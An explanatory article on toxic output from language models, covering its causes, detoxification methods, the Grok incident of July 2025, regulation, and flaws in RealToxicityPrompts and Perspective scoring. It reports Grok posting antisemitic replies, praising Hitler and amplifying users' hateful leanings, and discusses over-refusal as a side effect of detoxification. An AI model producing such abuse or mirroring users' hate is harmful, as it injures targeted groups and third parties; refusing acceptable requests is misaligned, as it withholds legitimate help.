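# Toxic output from language models: why developers make it a priority, how it is reduced and how it is measured

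## What toxic output is and how a language model comes to produce it

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to act as assistants. Language models learn to write from very large collections of text, much of it from the web and some of it insults, slurs and threats. Without further training, a model reproduces some of this material. Researchers call this toxic output, and the work of reducing it detoxification.

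### What counts as toxic

Toxicity here means rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning language. Researchers have never agreed on a single stricter definition. Many papers use the one from the Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, dispute the validity of that definition, partly because abuse keeps some readers engaged. Other definitions are broader. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) includes hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment, and *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), an analysis of web text used for training, also includes pornography and misinformation. In practice, the people or program scoring the text determine what each study counts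 as toxic, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if their scoring methods are comparable.

Hate speech is the concept people most often confuse with toxicity. The working definition in the United Nations' *Hate Speech, Mis- and Disinformation* is communication that attacks or disparages a person or group because of who they are, such as their religion, nationality or gender. "You type like a sleepy tortoise, just give up" is mildly toxic but isn't hate speech, while "People from that country are all liars" is both. Hateful content can also be polite. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants a classified ad for a fun, active roommate, with white people excluded. Nothing in the ad is rude, but under the rule against hateful content the model should write it without the exclusion, though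 excluding parents would be acceptable.

Dangerous information is a separate matter because the harm lies in what a reader can do with it. A guide to breaking into a neighbour's email account can be courteous and contain no toxic words. Bias is harder to see in any single text. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content from language models, describes it as a systematic skew in what a model produces. A model that writes a thousand stories in which nearly every nurse is a woman and nearly every engineer is a man is biased, even though no single story would offend anyone. A toxicity classifier, which is a program trained to score how toxic a text appears (usually from 0 to 1), would probably give low scores to both the email guide and the stories.

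### Who asked for it

Users sometimes ask for abuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and OpenAI treats refusing as the mistake. Over-refusal means declining an acceptable request, or weakening the answer, because the request resembles a harmful one. It is a common side effect of training against toxicity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the policy against abuse is a default, which a request for a roast generally outranks. Users cannot override the rule on protected groups this way, so the model should not write new taunts for someone to use against a gay schoolmate. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found its hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

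The assistant can also abuse the user, as when a student asks for help with an essay and the assistant calls the student stupid. Or it can abuse someone else without being asked to. In OpenAI's example, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the assistant joins in with sarcasm about the coworker.

When a user requests toxic text, the developer mostly has to decide which requests the model should decline. Refusals can't prevent toxic text that nobody requested, so for that the developer has to change how the model ordinarily continues a conversation.

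### Why predicting text produces abuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software then picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers adjust the model's weights (the stored numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in existing documents. Anthropic, which develops Claude, lists books, news articles, code and web forum conversations as typical documents. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

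This objective does not favour civility. After two furious forum posts, the most likely third post is also furious, and a base model that predicted a gracious apology would be a worse predictor. So it continues hostile text with more hostility. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, measured the effect in seven openly available models. They used toxic and non-toxic prompts from an existing test collection and scored the continuations with the Perspective API. For two of the models, they also tested the "Instruct" version, which had been further trained to follow instructions. The figures below are worst-case toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

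| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.19 |

The extra training lowered every score, but the toxicity of the answer was still linked to that of the prompt. Llama's Instruct version scored higher on toxic prompts than its base version did on harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues read a selection of the more toxic outputs and found that the kind of toxicity in the prompt, such as insult or profanity, often carried over into the continuation.

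The scores for harmless prompts are also well above zero. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had studied this earlier in *RealToxicityPrompts*, giving five models the first halves of sentences from the web and collecting 25 continuations per opening from each. When the opening was non-toxic, OpenAI's GPT-2 still produced at least one toxic continuation in 48% of cases, and the other four models ranged from 44% to 60%. The rate for a single continuation is much lower, and for GPT-2 it would be about 2.6% if every opening carried the same risk. Even at that rate, a product with millions of users would produce a great deal of toxic text.

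A harmless opening can lead to toxic output because web text contains some abuse on almost every subject. The model therefore gives abusive continuations a small probability after almost any opening, and with repeated random picks it will eventually choose one. Its output then becomes part of the text it continues, so one insult makes further insults more likely. Some openings are also less harmless than they look. Gehman and colleagues found that the seemingly harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of", which has a well-known vulgar ending.

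Even with no opening text, each of the five models could be expected to produce at least one text scoring above 0.5 for toxicity within 100 attempts. One model, set to write in the style of Wikipedia, did markedly better than the others without an opening, but was nearly as toxic as they were when given openings from the web. Toxicity evidently depends on both the training text and the prompt.

Estimates put the toxic share of training text at a few percent of documents, which is enough for a model to learn to produce toxic output. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of documents were toxic in GPT-2's training collection and 2.1% in a public imitation of it, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities from the original. *Towards Safer Pretraining* uses a broader definition and finds 4.1% in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 3.9% in FineWeb, a filtered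 collection. All these estimates rely on automatic scoring, and their definitions of toxicity differ.

### Where developers can act

There are five main places to intervene, listed here from the earliest to the latest.

- Training data: developers can remove or rewrite toxic documents before the model learns from them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) is a recent attempt to clean the dataset itself.
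- Fine-tuning: this is further training, after pre-training, that changes the model's weights, either on example answers to imitate or on judgements of which of two answers is better. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes the aim as promoting knowledgeable, helpful responses and suppressing harmful ones.
- The system prompt: the developer places standing instructions ahead of the conversation, for example an order to turn any toxic opening in a constructive direction. The weights stay as they are.
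- Activations during generation: developers can alter the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes, a technique known as steering. This too leaves the weights alone.
- Filters on the output: a separate program checks the text and blocks what it flags. OpenAI counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers of its products that lie outside the model.

The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks three ways of shaping a model's personality from least to most effect and effort: prompting, steering and training. The lecture is about character in general, so whether this order holds for toxicity would need to be tested.

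### Activations and directions

Steering requires some idea of what goes on inside a model. A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, does arithmetic on it and passes the altered list to the next layer. The smallest version of GPT-2 has twelve layers, and each list has 768 numbers. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but it computes new activations for every text.

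Suppose the list had only two entries, so that each text could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. We could run a hundred insulting comments and a hundred civil ones through the model, read the two numbers at a chosen layer, and plot the insulting comments in red and the civil ones in blue. If the red dots gathered to the right of the blue ones, an arrow from the centre of the blue dots to the centre of the red would be a toxicity direction, v = (average of the red dots) − (average of the blue dots). A new text's position along the arrow roughly measures how toxic it is. The arithmetic is the same in 768 dimensions. The simplest kind of steering subtracts a multiple of v from the activations as the model writes.

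The picture is simplified. If the insulting comments are also shorter than the civil ones, or more often about politics, the arrow will point partly towards brevity or politics. A clear gap between red and blue shows only that a layer's activations contain information about toxicity. To learn whether that information affects the choice of the next token, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model then writes.

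### Perplexity, and the need for a second number

A model that answered every prompt with a row of full stops would have a perfect toxicity score. Any detoxification result therefore needs a second number showing how much the model got worse at other things. This is usually perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text.

The calculation starts from cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that developers push down during pre-training. Take a text of N tokens, note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

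loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among just under three equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. They can measure the altered model's perplexity on ordinary human writing, where a rise suggests that the intervention damaged its command of the language. Or they can check the altered model's fluency by having a second, unaltered model score its output. Both methods can mislead. Dull, repetitive text is easy to predict, so the second model can score it too favorably. Human writing contains some insults, which a detoxified model should predict less well than before,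 so part of a rise may be intended. Perplexity on ordinary text also doesn't measure over-refusal.

Some researchers use human judgement instead of perplexity or alongside it. For *CausalDetox* (2026), raters each judged 60 continuations of toxic prompts, rating toxicity and fluency separately, without knowing which model had written them. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), a steering study, applies a coherence check earlier, when choosing a strong prompt to compare its method with. The researchers tried everything from a one-line order to long lists of rules and kept the prompt with the lowest toxicity among those that still gave coherent text. Without the coherence condition, they could have chosen a prompt that made the model produce gibberish. Researchers still have to decide how much loss of text quality to accept, and two studies that set different limits can rank the same methods differently.

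## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the reasons toxicity is a priority

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On X, the social network Musk also owns, users can tag Grok's account under any post to ask a question, and it replies publicly. On 8 July 2025, some of its replies were antisemitic and some praised Adolf Hitler. Developers had already treated toxic output as a serious problem for years. The Grok case is a useful example of why, because xAI published the instructions it blamed and Musk then named a different cause.

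### The posts and their removal

According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That holiday weekend, the company also changed Grok's public system prompt. The new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

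At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made another change, this time to code that runs before the model does. The worst exchanges of the next day were about a troll who, under the name Cindy Steinberg, had called the children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok answered questions about the account with a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, then described rounding people up and putting them in camps as an effective response. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a version of Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. Users had deliberately provoked some of these answers, but according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), others came without such prompting.

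xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time, so the bot kept posting for some three hours or more after its developers knew of the problem. The company then paused Grok's replies and worked on removing the posts. It also announced, through Grok's account, that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in other words to filter the output. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The same day xAI replaced the model, Grok 3, with Grok 4, a release that it had planned before the incident.

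### Prompt or training

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. In a statement that Engadget quotes at length, it traced the posts to the code change of 7 July, which had restored old instructions that xAI no longer intended to use. To find the harmful lines, the team ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stopped. It named three lines: a description of the bot as not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response", and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

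According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging answers ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. This is plausible, because an assistant told to match a thread's tone is being told to revert to how a base model handles hostile text.

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Within a day Musk had contradicted this. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as the technology site Maginative reports. A foundation model is the large general model on which a company builds its products. Musk expected the next one to be much better because xAI was choosing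 its training data more carefully.

The two explanations are compatible. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The lines changed how readily the model imitated the posts around it, while the catchphrase and the approval of camps must have come from those posts or from the training text. Musk's failed attempt to write a better prompt suggests that instructions could not fully control what the model had learned, though this is weak evidence because he described the attempt in only one sentence.

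The evidence for xAI's explanation is also weaker than it appears. Within about a day the company removed the old instructions, added a filter and replaced the model, so outsiders can't tell from Grok's later behaviour which step worked. Only the ablations separate the causes, and xAI gave no figures for them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and blames Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. It also notes that xAI discloses little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

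Prompts had caused problems at xAI before. In February 2025 an employee changed Grok's prompt to make it ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. The July instructions arrived through old code, so the promised review evidently did not cover every way text could reach the model.

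The explanations call for different fixes. A developer can repair a prompt in minutes, but someone can break it again just as fast. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. Retraining a foundation model is slow and expensive, but it would affect every product built on the model. Training was arguably also at fault even if xAI's account is entirely right. The three lines called for bluntness and a human tone. A model with well-trained limits might have become rude in response, but it should not have recommended Hitler.

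### Why developers give toxicity priority

The most direct reason to make toxicity a priority is that it harms people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas. It put toxic language in the same area as discrimination and exclusion because such language can offend people, harm them psychologically and incite hatred or violence. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, warned that Grok's posts would "amplify and encourage the antisemitism that is already surging on X", as quoted by Maginative. Much of this harm falls on people who never chose to use the product, such as a Jewish user of X who comes across Grok's posts in someone else's thread.

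Another reason is that models can produce toxic text without being asked for it. Many harmful uses of a language model require a user with a harmful purpose, but Gehman and colleagues found that abuse can follow an innocent prompt. A developer that does nothing about toxicity therefore releases a product that occasionally insults people.

Even a low rate of toxic output can affect many people when a model is widely used. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 introduces the aim of minimising harm by comparing AI to any system "that interacts with hundreds of millions of users". Grok also publishes its answers publicly and automatically on X, whereas an offensive reply in a private chat reaches one person, who may report it. Other users could build on Grok's offensive replies in the same thread, which gave the model more hostile text to match. Microsoft had the same problem in March 2016, when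 it withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launch because users had led it to post racist and antisemitic messages.

Companies also have their own interests to protect, as their published documents state. One of the three goals OpenAI lists in the 2025 Model Spec is to maintain its "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, says that the company's more specific guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints or reputation. It adds that help which creates serious risks could compromise Anthropic's reputation and mission. It is less clear how much toxic output harms a company commercially in practice. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200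 million.

Toxicity also gets priority for the practical reason that it is easy to measure. Checking whether a model gives fair legal advice requires lawyers, but developers have long had the Perspective API to score toxicity. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also mention moderation tools that the company gives to developers who build on its models. Automated scoring lets a team test thousands of outputs after every change and lets researchers compare methods. It probably also draws more attention to rude words than they deserve compared with harms that no classifier can detect.

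A newer concern is that teaching a model to be toxic may also make it behave badly in unrelated matters. Askell and Carlsmith write more generally in Anthropic's constitution that training Claude to show even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is.

### Regulators and courts

Toxic output exposes developers to legal risk, though the degree varies. Few laws deal specifically with hateful text from a chatbot, so authorities have mostly applied laws on speech or on platforms. Within days of the July posts, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content after the bot insulted President Erdoğan. Insulting the president is a crime under Article 299 of the country's penal code. Grok had also insulted Polish politicians, and Poland's government announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission.

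The Commission enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, whose Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content. These duties apply to X, and they cover Grok because the bot is built into X. The Commission later sent X questions about the antisemitic posts. In November 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office told the Associated Press that it had expanded an existing criminal investigation of X to include French-language posts by Grok that cast doubt on the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Holocaust denial has been an offence under French press law since 1990.

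Britain's regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X has given Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it responds when users report suspected hate or terrorist material. X had become faster at reviewing such material, but Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively it removes illegal posts, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This monitoring covers hateful content on X in general, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ofcom's separate inquiry into Grok is about sexual deepfakes.

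Images have brought xAI more legal trouble than hateful text has. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok undress people in photographs, including children, and in January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. An EU ban on tools that produce fake nudes took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle treats the case as a test of enforcement and asks what anyone can expect for more contested harmful content if regulators fail here. Hateful text is more contested because countries differ greatly on which insults or political opinions should be illegal, whereas almost everyone agrees that sexual images of children should be.

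Developers can also face private lawsuits. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI in July 2026 under privacy and data protection law over sexualised fake images of her. Her lawyers argue that the case is the first to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). If a court holds a developer responsible for what its model produces about a person, the same reasoning could apply to abusive text.

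### What the written rules forbid and allow

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 prohibited hateful content directed at protected groups through a root-level rule, which even a company building on the model could not override. The rule covered slurs, insults and any language that "demeans or dehumanizes" people on grounds such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The default against abusing individuals was weaker. The instruction to avoid swearing was weaker still, a guideline that a user could override by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

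In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to what happened on X, a user asks for all the reasons why Christians should be put into camps. The model should refuse, and may offer to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life or the history of religious persecution. Under such a rule, a system prompt telling the model not to fear giving offence would not have permitted Grok's answer about Hitler, because the rule takes priority over the prompt. Whether a model follows this ranking depends on its training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

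OpenAI's rules allow a good deal of hateful language in some contexts. If a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful, OpenAI wants the model to quote a real example, label it as propaganda and explain how it dehumanises people. Quoting it without critical framing breaks the rules. The model may also translate, summarise or classify offensive text that the user supplies. OpenAI argues that this adds little risk because the user already has the text, and that content moderators need such help.

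The 2025 rule on hateful content is less clear about fiction. It allows critical, analytical and educational contexts but, unlike the neighbouring rule on erotica and gore, doesn't list artistic ones. A novelist who wants convincing dialogue for a racist character would have to rely on the words "properly contextualized", and careful readers could disagree about whether a scene qualifies.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values that now organise the spec, two of which are relevant to toxicity. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, and care includes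 attention to the people affected and to social norms. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

Mowshowitz objected to some of the cuts. OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity when it retired its style guidance, but Mowshowitz argues that loving humanity was never a matter of style. The new text also puts more emphasis on lawbreaking and less on physical harm in explaining the purpose of root-level rules.

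Anthropic relies less on rules. Askell and Carlsmith prefer to cultivate judgement, and they reserve fixed prohibitions for cases where an error would be very serious or where people have strong incentives to manipulate the model. They concede that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. The trade-off is difficult for toxic output. Judgement handles a novelist's request better than a list of forbidden words would, but Grok's users were trying to manipulate the bot, and Askell and Carlsmith think firm rules work best in that situation.

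### The political and free-expression objections

President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's posts. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts what models produce. One of its examples is a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On this view, developers have built one side's opinions about race and sex into their products in the name of safety. The order applies to government purchases and does not forbid companies to sell other kinds of models.

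Musk also complained about training data after the incident, writing that the internet contains vast amounts of left-wing nonsense and much less from the right, with little in between. The Decoder describes Grok as his political counterweight to models such as ChatGPT. His search for better material shows how hard the correction is. When he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training, the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had killed millions.

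The objection's premise is sound, since developers choose which groups to protect and what counts as demeaning them. Most people would probably accept the distinction OpenAI draws in its roommate example between excluding parents and excluding white people, but they would disagree about many statements on gender or immigration. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that all models are "aligned" to some set of ideals or preferences.

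If Blackburn is right, though, removing the rules would not make a model neutral. With its loosened instructions, Grok took on the opinions expressed in the threads it was replying to. People also disagree less about the worst cases than the rhetoric suggests. xAI sells Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but it still deleted these posts and apologised for them. People disagree more seriously about statements that some consider hateful and others consider true.

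xAI's answer to that dispute is a condition about evidence. The system prompt that it published after the incident still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided that they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". OpenAI's answer is a default of objectivity. Users can ask the model to argue for a side, but under the 2026 Model Spec it should not adopt a viewpoint merely because it guesses that the user would like to hear it. That addresses one of the faults that xAI found in Grok, which had picked up its users' leanings and reinforced them. Neither policy settles who decides what counts as good evidence or as an objective answer.

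Some objectors care more about being treated as adults than about politics. They may want crude jokes, violent stories or an argument with an unpleasant character, and they see no reason for a company to supervise this. OpenAI reports that many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode" after it published the first Model Spec in 2024, and it has been exploring how to permit erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. xAI went further, according to Asato's lawyers. They found that Grok's instructions place no limits on offensive material or on dark and violent themes in adult sexual fiction, and they call this a deliberate choice that should have legal consequences. Musk has criticised Britain's online safety laws as a restriction on free speech.

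Developers accept much of this argument. When OpenAI announced an earlier Model Spec, it endorsed the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". Askell and Carlsmith reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" and want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. The case for allowing toxic output is strongest in a private conversation, where the person who reads the insult requested it, and much weaker for a bot that posts in public about third parties.

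Filtering out toxic text can also harm the people it is meant to protect, because filters can remove harmless writing by and about minorities.

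## RealToxicityPrompts and the Perspective API: the standard test and its scorer

Developers have used the Perspective API, Jigsaw's free scoring service, both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on it. The usual test is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman called it "really the standard evaluation technique" and said that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it. Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026, after which the test as published will have no scorer.

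### How the test works

The dataset contains 99,442 sentence openings. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, and a random sample would have contained few, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt.

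The researchers then scored the two halves of each sentence separately and labelled as toxic the roughly 22,000 prompts that scored 0.5 or higher. Toxicity was usually confined to one half of a sentence, so many of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts come from sentences that ended in abuse. This makes even the non-toxic prompts somewhat harder than everyday text.

Testing a model takes four steps:

1. The model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time.
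2. Perspective scores each continuation without its prompt.
3. For each prompt, the researchers note the highest of the 25 scores and whether any score reached 0.5.
4. They average the highest scores over all prompts, which gives the expected maximum toxicity. The share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more is the toxicity probability.

Suppose a model continues two prompts five times each. The first set of continuations scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62 and 0.04, and the highest score in the second set is 0.10. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.36. The toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts led to a toxic continuation, even though only one of the ten continuations was toxic.

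Gehman and colleagues published these results for two of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |

GPT-3 had roughly 1,500 times as many weights as the small GPT-2, yet the two were about equally toxic. This may be because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's.

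These figures are out of date. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT models, reports an expected maximum toxicity below 0.13 and a toxicity probability of around 1% for OpenAI's later chat models on non-toxic prompts. Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime, but the known effects of retraining are much smaller than the drop in scores. An adversarial system prompt that encouraged rude and disrespectful language could still make the later models produce toxic text.

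### Why the number of samples matters

The toxicity probability depends heavily on how many continuations the researchers draw. If a share p of continuations is toxic and every prompt carries the same risk, the chance that all n continuations are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one toxic continuation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, its toxicity probability is 40% with 25 samples, 18% with ten and 10% with five, even with the same scorer. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with more samples, since the highest of 25 scores will usually exceed the highest of five. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduced a multilingual language model, warns that both metrics depend on the number of samples.

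The difference affects HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced. HELM uses 1,000 of the prompts and draws five continuations for each. Two equally toxic models could score 40% in a paper that followed the original method and 10% in HELM, and a reader who compared those scores might conclude that the second model was far safer.

No formula can reliably convert between the overall share of toxic continuations and the toxicity probability, because prompts differ in risk. In an extreme case, if 2% of prompts always produced toxic text and the rest never did, both figures would be 2% for any number of samples per prompt. To convert a published figure, a researcher would need to know how the toxic continuations were spread across the prompts.

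Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found further differences between HELM and the original test. HELM's default settings could lead some models to write the same continuation five times, making the extra samples useless. HELM also used Perspective's score for only the first section the service identified in a text, whereas the original test used the score for the whole text.

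HELM's main measure is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. A plain fraction would be easier to compare across studies because it does not grow with the number of samples. But HELM counts identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once and still divides by five, so a model that repeated one insult five times would get 20% for that prompt instead of 100%.

Other studies have changed the test in different ways. *Whispering Experts* (2024), on reducing toxicity by intervening inside a model, keeps the 25 continuations per prompt but samples 5,000 prompts and uses a different classifier. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, draws one continuation per prompt. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, uses only toxic prompts and reports the share of continuations that are safe. Because of these differences,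 the studies' results on RealToxicityPrompts can't be compared directly.

### Harder, subtler and multilingual prompts

Some researchers use only the hardest prompts. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which each of the five models they tested produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) explains that the dataset marks such prompts as "challenging", and later work such as *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses about 1,199 of them. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves, and at least a tenth come from unreliable news sites or from communities that Reddit had banned or restricted.

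This challenge subset is convenient for comparing detoxification methods because a small number of prompts produces plenty of toxic text. It can't show how often a model would produce offensive text in ordinary use. The selection also depended on models from 2020 and that year's version of Perspective, so the prompts are not necessarily the hardest for a newer model.

ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues released in 2022, covers implicit hate, such as a hint that members of a minority avoid honest work. A scorer that relies on slurs will probably miss it. The dataset consists of 274,000 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups, including Muslims, disabled people and Native Americans. It includes both hateful and harmless statements about the same groups, so a classifier can't separate the two merely by noticing that a text mentions Muslims. Researchers use the dataset to train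 classifiers and to prompt language models. Because a model wrote the statements, they may differ from the implicit hate that people write.

RealToxicityPrompts is also entirely in English. Translation is the easiest way to extend it to other languages, but translators can miss what makes a phrase offensive in another culture, and translation software can make a text more or less toxic by mistake. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) therefore draws its prompts in 17 languages from a search of more than 100 million web documents. The texts were again sampled evenly from the four quarters of Perspective's scale and split in half, giving 25,000 prompts per language and 425,000 in all. The prompts are much longer, averaging about 400 tokens, because they come from whole documents rather than sentences.

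Toxic text was hard to find in some languages. One of the two source collections already excluded pages containing words from a list of obscenities. In nine languages, including French, Arabic and Polish, fewer than one text in 10,000 was toxic. Jain and colleagues filled the gap with about 70,000 machine-translated prompts, 17% of the total. The toxicity scores of originals and translations had a 0.725 correlation, so most translations, but not all, were roughly as toxic as the original.

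Jain and colleagues tested 62 models with 5,000 prompts per language, drawing ten continuations for each prompt. The multilingual models they compared were least toxic in Russian and Dutch and highly toxic in Hindi and Czech. They suggest that models see little Hindi in training and get little safety training in it. The comparison depends on Perspective being equally strict in every language, and other research gives reasons to doubt that it is.

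### What Perspective measures

Perspective is a classifier that Jigsaw trained on online comments labelled by human raters. It launched in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. It returns a toxicity score as well as scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, among others, but researchers have mostly used only the toxicity score. The service was fast, worked in 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

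Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In most of them, researchers relied on it to produce or check their results: they compared other classifiers with it in 83 papers, and used it to evaluate language models in 61, study online discussion in 50 and filter training data in 29. The remaining 18 papers were critiques of the tool.

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective on a small scale. Three of them judged the toxicity of 100 web documents, and their judgements matched Perspective's scores in 88% of cases. For 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%. Perspective was thus less reliable on text written by models, which is what it scores in the test.

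Scoring errors have a large effect on this test because it checks whether at least one of a prompt's continuations is toxic. If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of clean texts, a model that never writes anything toxic would still have at least one of 25 continuations flagged for 22% of prompts. The resulting toxicity probability of 22% might look like a serious problem.

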